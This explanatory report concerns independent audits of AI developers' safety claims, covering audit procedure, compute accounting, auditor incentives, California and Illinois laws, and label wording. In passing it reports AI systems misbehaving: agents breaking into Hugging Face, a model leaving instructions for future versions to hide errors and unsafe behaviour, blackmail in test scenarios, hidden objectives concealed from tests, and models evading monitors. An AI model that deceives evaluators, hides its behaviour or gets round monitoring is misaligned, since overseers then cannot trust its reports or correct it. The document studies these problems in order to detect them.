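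Transluce, a non-profit research lab, does the work closest to checking a developer's reported figures. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access, and it intends to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI pilots but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

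The AAL-2 date therefore seems to have slipped by at least several months. METR's access at Anthropic is close to what that level requires, and may exceed it in places, but access alone does not amount to a completed audit. AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027 because it would let auditors examine any system or decision, and both companies still limit what auditors may see.

### An audit of the invented label

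None of these engagements involves comparing a figure with a label's cut-off, so the invented label needs its own procedure. Suppose a developer reports an average of nine violations per 1,000 prompts over three runs, and says it used 10.6% of its research and development compute for safety research. The auditor could check these claims in eight steps.

| Step | What the auditor does | What would block the label |
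|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version | Records the exact model, filters, instructions and tools | The developer can't show which version it tested |
| 2. Obtain all runs | Compares the reported runs with server logs | An unreported run on the official prompts, or an unexplained gap in the logs |
| 3. Repeat a sample | Repeats one run; has people regrade some responses | Regrading puts the average above ten |
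| 4. Add unseen prompts | Tests the system on new prompts of the same kind | A follow-up test confirms a rate above 1% |
| 5. Match the product | Tests the service through ordinary customer accounts | Customers get a different model or weaker filters |
| 6. Reconcile the compute | Compares job records with the total capacity of the chips | Unexplained use that could bring the share below 10% |
| 7. Sample the jobs | Checks that selected jobs ran and used the recorded compute | Errors that could bring the share below 10% |
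| 8. Test the classification | Classifies the same jobs without seeing the developer's categories | The share is below 10% after correction |

For step 1, the auditor can record a hash of the model, a short code computed from its file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, so matching hashes show that two copies are identical. The auditor also needs to record hashes of the filters and instructions.

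The logs in step 2 show whether the developer left out a bad result. For example, three runs with 8, 9 and 10 violations average 9, but a fourth with 15 would raise the average to 10.5. The developer may have left out the fourth run for an innocent reason, such as a server crash, which it should be able to document. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

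As part of step 3, the auditor repeats the measurement, which is called reperformance. A chatbot's answers vary, so the repeat won't match exactly. If the system averages nine violations per run, two independent runs would differ by nine or more less than 5% of the time. A repeat with 18 would therefore need an explanation.

Repeating a run with the same automated grader would also repeat the grader's mistakes, so people need to check its results. The three reported runs contain 27 violations and 2,973 responses that the grader marked as harmless. Suppose people read 300 of the responses marked harmless and find three violations. At that rate, the grader missed about 30 violations, and the true average is about 19 per run instead of nine. Even at the low end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, the grader would have missed eight violations and the average would be 11.7, so the developer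 would not get the label.

The new prompts in step 4 can reveal a system that has learned the test. The model in the earlier example had a violation rate of 0.9% on the official prompts and 3% on unseen ones. On 300 new prompts, it would produce more than three violations about 98% of the time. But a good system with a true rate of 0.8% would also produce more than three about 22% of the time, so this result should lead to a larger test before anyone refuses the label.

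For step 5, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures. The auditor might send the same harmless prompts to the tested model and the public service, then compare how often particular words appear in the responses. A developer may also route some customers to a different version. If 5% of accounts get a version with weaker filters, an auditor with 59 randomly assigned accounts has a 95% chance of encountering it.

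### Following the compute

The last three steps are a form of compute accounting, which means tracking chip use to confirm that a company used its chips as it says. Suppose the developer has 100,000 identical chips. Over a year they provide 876 million chip-hours, which the auditor can check against purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use.

| Use in the developer's records | Million chip-hours |
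|---|---|
| Serving customers | 440 |
| Research and development, including 38 for safety | 360 |
| Idle or under repair | 40 |
| Unexplained | 36 |
| Total | 876 |

The reported safety share is 38 million out of 360 million chip-hours, or 10.6%. If the unexplained chip-hours all went to other research, the share would be 38 million out of 396 million, or 9.6%. Before the auditor can accept the claim, the developer needs to show that at least 16 million of the 36 million unexplained chip-hours weren't used for research. A developer with a reported share of 20% could leave the whole gap unexplained and still qualify.

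In step 7, the auditor picks jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and checks them against the code, the staff responsible and the results. This developer needs a fairly large sample because its share is close to the cut-off. Only 2 million of the 38 million safety chip-hours, about 5%, can be misclassified before the share falls below 10%. To be 95% confident that misclassification is below that level, the auditor needs 56 selections without an error. If safety research had taken 20% of research compute, half of it could be misclassified before the share fell below 10%, and five selections without an error would be enough. The auditor should also sample jobs recorded as customer service, because a developer could hide research there to make total research compute look smaller.

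Step 8 requires judgement. Two reviewers could classify each project using the label's written definition, without knowing which category the developer chose, then compare their answers. Interviews help when a project's purpose is unclear, but the auditor needs the right to use what it hears. Under Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a label's auditor worked under the same terms and an engineer admitted that a "safety" run was ordinary post-training, the auditor would still need a document to prove it.

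This procedure needs AAL-2 access and can miss anything that level of access doesn't reveal. An undisclosed cluster of 10,000 chips used only for capability research would add 87.6 million chip-hours and reduce the true safety share to 8.5%. The developer's records could still balance, because neither the chips nor their jobs would appear in them. Finding the cluster would probably require the more complete compute accounting of AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues say is technically hard to do well.

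Anthropic names compute as an example of commercially sensitive information it can't publish, and offers evaluators access instead. A certifier could choose to publish only whether the share was above 10%, but the auditor would have to see the underlying accounts.

### Correct figures and wrong conclusions

Even an accurate audit can mislead if readers apply its result too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

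An auditor may examine only the developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose the main chatbot has a violation rate of 0.4% and handles 30% of the developer's requests, while the other products average 2%. The chatbot deserves the label, but the rate across all requests of this kind is about 1.5%, so a reader would be wrong to take the label as a verdict on the developer.

A second kind of error occurs when a system changes after testing, because results for last month's filters may not apply to this month's product. A third comes from assuming that parts that are safe separately are also safe together. A model may refuse to write a complete piece of malware but answer a series of innocent-looking questions, and a user or another program can combine the answers into malware. A test that grades one response at a time would record no violation.

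The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the service's filters, so a violation rate measured with those filters does not measure what the thief can do with the model.

Audits of finished products also miss risks that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose long before the last stage of development, so Apollo argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo supplies the kind of evaluation it recommends, but a test of a released chatbot can't cover what a developer's unreleased models do inside the company.

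Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should study the company as a whole, including its models, chips and decision-making. A narrow product label is still legitimate if it claims only what the auditor checked. The auditor should at least obtain a list of the developer's other systems, so that readers can see which ones the audit did not cover.

### What secure hardware can prove

Parts of the audit depend on trusting the developer's logs and its claim about which model it ran. Special hardware can reduce that dependence. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a computer that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter.

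The procedure works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded. The developer and the auditor check this statement.
2. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test prompts and grading software. Neither can see the other's material.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a record that ties together the hashes of the model and the test, and the result. It publishes this record in a public log.
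4. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed environment, the hardware checks that its hash matches the one in the record. The customer receives proof that the response came from the tested model.

This would help with several problems in a developer-run test. The developer never sees the prompts, so it can't train on them afterwards. It can't change the result or deploy a different model unnoticed. The check also catches accidental mix-ups between versions.

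The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the available memory. On 500 prompts from a test of toxic responses, the compressed model gave toxic output 2.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the full version on an ordinary graphics chip. Compression had a larger effect on general knowledge, lowering accuracy from 58.9% to 51.4%. A signed result for a compressed model therefore needs separate evidence that it also applies to the full one.

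Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of the sealed environment at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but the prices in their table imply a larger gap. The sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The 21.7 figure matches an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. The invented label would be inexpensive at either ratio. Three runs of 1,000 prompts, with about 300 tokens each, would cost $52, though they would take almost six days on one machine.

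The size of frontier models is a bigger obstacle, because they need many chips working together and the secure hardware that Schnabl and colleagues considered doesn't support that. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version on secure graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

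Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Running the audit separately on several makers' hardware would let users choose which record to trust. But it would also give an attacker more chances to steal the model or the prompts, since compromising any one environment would be enough.

Above all, the signature proves only that a stated test, run on a stated model, produced a stated result. If the test uses 1,000 easy prompts or a grader that misses a third of violations, the hardware will still certify the misleading figure. The design also makes grading errors harder to find, because the environment releases only a single combined result and people can't reread the responses. A label that used this design would need to give the auditor a secure way to inspect a sample of the responses.

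Similar records could support the developer's figure for the share of compute spent on safety research. A signed log could show that a job ran particular code for 10,000 chip-hours, but someone would still have to decide whether the job was safety research.

### Can tests of behaviour support the claim?

Some researchers object that even a perfect test of behaviour is the wrong evidence for certain claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) focuses on claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests gives the same responses as a model without one, so an auditor can't tell them apart by their test results.

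They call a claim "fragile" if independent checkers can't reproduce the evidence under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. "Audit gap" is their term for the difference between the access needed to check a claim and the access independent checkers have. Of the seven laws and policies they examine most closely, only Singapore's includes some requests for claims that checkers can routinely verify. They judge that California's SB 53 assumes access that independent checkers don't yet have in practice.

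Seth and Sankarapu's argument still allows many ordinary labels. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model *has* a capability, or to measure bias and robustness within stated limits. The invented label's violation rate is a limited claim of this kind, though it too would be unreliable if the system could tell it was being tested. A label that said "this model has no hidden objectives" would be unreliable however many prompts its auditor used.

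One reply is that a test can be useful evidence without being proof. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that its tests would detect such an objective half the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. If the tests would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. It stays at 10% only if the model can hide the objective perfectly. This weakens the argument that behavioural tests should not be used at all. But the calculation needs a detection rate, and nobody knows that rate for a model that may be hiding something.

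Researchers can get a rough estimate by planting a hidden objective in a model and challenging others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such exercise, in which teams with tools for studying the model's internals clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. They also cite probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In realistic tests, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

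Probes have limits too. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive and a probe has a false alarm rate of 1%, roughly ten of every 11 responses it flags are honest. Probes also need access to the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu say that research on those internals isn't mature enough to close the gap alone, and they propose adding it to voluntary testing arrangements.

Outsiders have since gained some of that access. Seth and Sankarapu based their ratings on what checkers could routinely get under voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, analyse its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks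 the arrangement looks more like contract work than an outside assessment. Still, it shows that a developer can let outsiders study a frontier model's internals when it wants to.

Another reply is to break the claim into parts that an auditor can try to disprove, an approach that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends. For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims:

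- training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims let the auditor use training records and months of internal use as well as test responses. A model that hides bad behaviour from a final test may have shown it earlier. UA.News reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI could find this because the model had left a visible record. The fourth claim supports the rest, since a clean record is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected a problem. Apollo's approach strengthens the evidence but can't prove that a model has no hidden objective.

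How often governments demand such proof is also debatable. A developer can publish the risk summary that SB 53 requires without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can meet a law's requirements even when nobody can verify the underlying claim. The "demands" they describe are partly their interpretation of what must be true for these laws to work.

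A developer can sometimes claim that monitors and restrictions would prevent serious damage even if a model had harmful intentions, rather than claim that it has none. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which giving models a way to escalate their concerns substantially reduced blackmail in test scenarios, but they object that the underlying tendency remained. That matters if the model can get around the controls, but an auditor can attack the controls and count how often they fail. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring this way, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test.

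Even then, the results may not carry over from the test to normal use, whether or not the model is deceptive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that assessments become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can affect the outcome.

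## Choosing, paying and overseeing the auditors

All these checks depend on the auditor being willing to report a bad result. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose its next contract by reporting one.

Suppose an auditor has four clients of equal size, and any client that fails an audit will hire a different auditor next year. Failing a client honestly costs the auditor a quarter of its income. If the auditor falsely passes the client instead, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it loses its licence and all four clients. The false pass is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above one in four. With 20 clients, an honest fail costs only 5% of income, so it becomes the more profitable choice once the chance of discovery is above 5%. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them will have few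 clients and a strong reason to please each one.

This calculation leaves out the auditor's reputation. Buyers put more trust in a pass from a strict auditor, but developers who expect to fail will look for a lenient one. An auditor may also lose its impartiality without meaning to. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

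### An experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited in three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report, but plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

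The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the system changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
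4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows the results for particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

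| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but repeat readings showed 59% above it. As with the EU's refrigerators, only the reported figures bunched just below the limit. The plants had not adjusted their equipment to stop just short of it, so the auditors most likely made up convenient numbers.

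The old system also hid how clean some of the cleanest plants were. The repeat readings included more very low values than the auditors' reports did, perhaps because writing down a figure just below the limit cost less than taking a proper sample. A developer with an unusually safe AI system could likewise get no credit for the extra safety if its auditor cared only about getting it past the cut-off.

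Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement can't be due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one.

The plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction was mainly in water pollutants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*.

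The dirtiest plants reduced pollution the most, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Accurate reports probably changed what plants did because the regulator could act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors will stop measuring. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further.

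The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Gujarat found them convincing enough to reform its audit system statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

### Which reforms could work for AI

Payment from a central pool is the easiest reform to copy. The certifier of the invented label could adopt it without a new law by charging every applicant a fixed fee in advance and hiring the auditors itself. If five developers paid $1.2 million each, the $6 million pool would cover five audits at $1 million each, the lowest estimate for the AAL-2 level of access that the label needs, and leave $1 million for repeat checks. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's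 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature.

With a pool, an auditor no longer loses a client by honestly failing a developer, so even a small chance of being caught can outweigh the benefit of giving a false pass. But a certifier that depends on developers' fees now has a conflict of interest, because it may worry that they will switch to an easier label. Keeping the fee whether or not the developer passes helps with the current decision, but a fail could still reduce the next year's applications.

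Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified auditors. With three to choose from, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and it can easily stay on good terms with all three. If one has advised the developer and another knows nothing about compute accounting, only the third is eligible. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a company's systems work, so drawing a new one every year would waste much of that effort. The certifier could make a draw every three years where the pool is large enough and otherwise choose the auditor itself, which would be less random but would still prevent the developer from choosing.

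A developer may object to letting an auditor it didn't choose examine its most secret systems. The government can overrule that objection if the audit is compulsory, but a developer can decline to apply for a voluntary label. The certifier may therefore have to let the developer reject an auditor for a documented reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor.

Repeat checks work even with very few companies, because a second team can check parts of an audit. If the auditor's staff graded 3,000 chatbot responses and classified 50 computing jobs, the second team could regrade 600 responses and reclassify ten jobs. The certifier should choose a second team that doesn't compete for the same audits. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the repeat checks were not eligible to audit the plants they checked. University laboratories or government institutes could do the repeat checks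 for AI. They would need a frozen copy of the tested system, because a chatbot may change between the audit and the repeat check, which typically came ten days later in Gujarat.

Paying auditors for accuracy suits the parts of an audit that have a clear answer, such as adding up chip-hours. It works badly for classifying safety research, because a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward an auditor for guessing that team's opinions. Pay also shouldn't depend on a fresh run of test prompts, because an honest auditor could lose money through bad luck.

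### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit or stops them from choosing and paying their own auditors.

The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO may still have an incentive to give a favourable result so that the company hires it again.

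An organisation that applies to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have created a commission to publish two tiers of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The enacted law includes neither. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups, but it doesn't have to set a common pass mark. Two IVOs could therefore test the same chatbot with different prompts and graders, and its developer could hire the one with the easier test. A label that uses IVOs should specify the test they run.

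CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the bill also offered developers legal protection. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the person harmed would have had to prove otherwise. This protection could have greatly increased the reward for both safety work and manipulation.

The enacted law dropped that presumption, and an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court that it passed an audit, but the court can still find it liable, and an injured person could presumably use an audit that found problems. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards also does not in itself make a developer liable.

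The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not have an interest in the developer that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
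- They may not audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the developer.
- They may not assign anyone who had a major role in the audited work as the developer's employee in the past 12 months.
- Their staff may not seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit.

The last rule is weaker than it was in earlier drafts, which banned auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Now an auditor can join the developer the day after the audit ends. This matters in AI because developers can probably pay more than most of the organisations that audit them. A label's operator could restore the 12-month ban in its contracts with auditors, though in such a small field this might discourage some good people from becoming auditors.

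AB 1405 also requires each audit report to list the audit's limits, including any important gaps in access, and requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years. These are good rules for any label, but the law applies them to "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An audit for a voluntary label, such as a retest of 1,000 prompts, may fall outside that definition. An unregistered firm could then do the audit, and the certifier may have to write these two rules into its own contracts.

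Licensed accountants have to register, but they count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates complaints about them. Accountants can lose their licences for breaking their profession's long-established rules, but those rules developed around financial records, and it is less clear how well the board could judge a bad test of a chatbot.

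For other auditors, the agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. The law protects auditors' employees who report violations. But it doesn't require the agency to repeat a sample of audits, so a false pass that suits both the auditor and the developer may never be discovered.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards more required or expected audits. She also said safety audits work best with a defined standard to audit against, which SB 813 in its final form doesn't guarantee.

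### Required audits and other public schemes

Illinois's legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which would make audits compulsory. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its requirements, including the duty to follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs and must disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary. When the committee wrote its analysis, the governor had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

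In Illinois, the developer still chooses the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The audits also mainly check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, so a company with an undemanding framework could get a good report by following it.

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would add more supervision. Two members of Congress, one from each party, released it for discussion in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO for checks twice a year. A federal centre would license the IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and suspend those that broke the rules.

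| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Random assignment; central pool | Colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer | State agency, through designation and yearly reports |
| California's AB 1405 | No | The developer | State agency after complaints; accountancy board for accountants |
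| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | State officials can read the reports |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal centre |

The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on promises, so a company can drop its commitment to outside auditors without breaking the law. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their own embedded evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could see.

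Singapore and the UK have concentrated on whether auditors are competent. Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme accredits organisations that test AI systems. The British government's roadmap for AI assurance, published in September 2025, starts with assurance professionals and includes plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework. Competence is essential, since an honest auditor who can't read server logs will miss hidden test runs. But Gujarat's auditors reported false figures even though they had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years.

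### An overseer for the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee financial auditing in the United States. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. An AI equivalent could repeat parts of finished audits and compare how often different auditors give their clients a failing result.

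The argument for such a body is that buyers can't judge auditors any better than AI systems. A hospital sees one audit report and can't tell whether a stricter auditor would have reached the same conclusion. An overseer would see all the reports and the evidence behind them. The small number of frontier developers also makes close supervision affordable. An auditor with four clients may stay honest only if the chance of being caught is above one in four, and an overseer could raise the chance above that level by rechecking part of every frontier audit.

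Companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the PCAOB. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. An AI overseer modelled on the PCAOB would provide repeat checks like those in Gujarat, but not the random assignment of auditors or payment from a central pool. Its power to fine auditors would partly make up for this. It would do more good if it could also assign auditors to developers.

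California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate was for a modest scheme, which mainly covered enrolling auditors and receiving complaints about them. If 100 auditors shared the cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small non-profits. The bill changed after that estimate, so the actual fees may be lower. Developers could pay for the overseer instead, in proportion to their revenue.

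An overseer would also compete with auditors and developers for the same few experts. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, four business groups called the current AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the four, added that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. This was a fair criticism of a commission that would set standards for all those fields, but it is weaker against an overseer that could start with a dozen staff and would only check whether auditors of frontier models did what they reported.

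The shortage of experts makes the overseer more likely to end up serving the industry it supervises, a problem known as capture. The June draft of SB 813 reserved two of the commission's seven seats for companies that develop or use AI. The enacted law requires its working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know how developers could cheat and have a reason to expose their rivals, but they all benefit from an easy standard. An overseer could take their advice on methods and leave decisions about pass marks and penalties to people who don't work for developers.

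Critics also worry that audits protect large firms from competition. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, but 10% for one with $10 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers. A voluntary label can't avoid it so easily, because a start-up that can't afford the audit will look less safe than it is. Basing the audit fee on revenue would help. TechNet, a technology trade group, has made a related complaint about conflicting state rules, pointing to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. Such conflicts favor large companies, which can afford lawyers for every state. OpenAI said on its blog that it would prefer a federal requirement, CIO Dive reported, which would reduce these conflicts.

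Supporters of private verification reply that a government can't write good technical rules fast enough. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that technical requirements in a law may be obsolete before they take effect. The Omidyar Network, a funder of technology policy work, favoured having the state define the outcomes and independent experts check whether AI systems achieve them. This is a strong argument for leaving the testing to private organisations, but a weaker one for SB 813 as enacted, because the state no longer has to define the outcomes.

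Private testing can also be combined with stricter public control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that qualified third parties should have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Similarly, in Gujarat, private auditors took the readings and a public regulator could close a plant. The certifier of a voluntary label cannot stop a developer from selling its system, even if the audit finds serious problems.

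## Wording, renewing and withdrawing the label

The certifier decides the label's wording, how long a developer may display the label and when the developer has to take it down. The wording comes first, because nobody can fairly renew or withdraw a claim without knowing exactly what it was.

### Replacing "certified safe"

Suppose a chatbot called Model 4.2 meets both conditions of the invented label, and an auditor has confirmed the developer's figures. The developer would like to print "certified safe" on its website. A more accurate statement would be:

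> This label covers the English-language service of Model 4.2 with its standard filter. In March 2027 the service gave forbidden responses to 0.9% of 1,000 test prompts (average of three runs; limit 1%). In 2026 its developer used 10.6% of its research and development compute for safety research (minimum 10%). The developer measured both figures. Auditor A checked them at moderate assurance (AAL-2) and finished on 31 March 2027. This label does not cover the accuracy of answers, other versions or other products. It expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the public register shows a change.

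This is much less attractive than "certified safe", but each detail prevents a likely misunderstanding.

| Tempting phrase | What a reader may conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The chatbot won't harm anyone | Few forbidden responses to one set of prompts |
| "Under 1% harmful answers" | Fewer than one conversation in 100 goes wrong | 0.9% of 1,000 prompts written for a test |
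| "Independently tested" | An outsider ran the tests | The developer ran them, and an auditor repeated a sample |
| "Puts safety first" | The developer spends heavily on safety now | 10.6% of research and development compute in 2026 |

The tense matters too. "Gave forbidden responses to 0.9% of test prompts" describes a past result, while "Gives forbidden responses to less than 1% of such prompts" is a claim about the system's true rate. Nine violations in 1,000 prompts can't support that claim, because the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 1.6%. A certifier that wants to use the present tense needs a guard band, which means setting the passing threshold below the rate stated on the label.

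The badge could read "Model 4.2: test results checked, March 2027" and link to the full statement. The badge has to be accurate even for buyers who never follow the link, so it should not include the word "safe".

A designer can also test the wording on people before using it. Judd and McGregor propose judging shortened labels in user studies by whether the label informs people's decisions, whether people reach accurate conclusions about the hazards, and whether they feel able to make an informed decision. Accuracy should count most, because someone who has misread a label may still feel well informed. The certifier could show the draft to 200 people and ask whether it means that the chatbot's medical answers are correct. If 60 say yes, the draft needs more work.

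### What people take from a label

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied how the public reacts to an AI certificate. They used the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss digital-services label whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. They interviewed 12 people who didn't work with AI, then surveyed 302 Swiss adults.

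The label eased the interviewees' worries about who could see data, how companies stored it and whether they passed it on. It did much less to ease their worries about performance. One interviewee wanted to know whether the system had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some warned that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI and 21% disagreed.

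The invented label has the same gap, because a chatbot can give very few forbidden responses and still get many facts wrong. The statement above therefore explicitly excludes accuracy.

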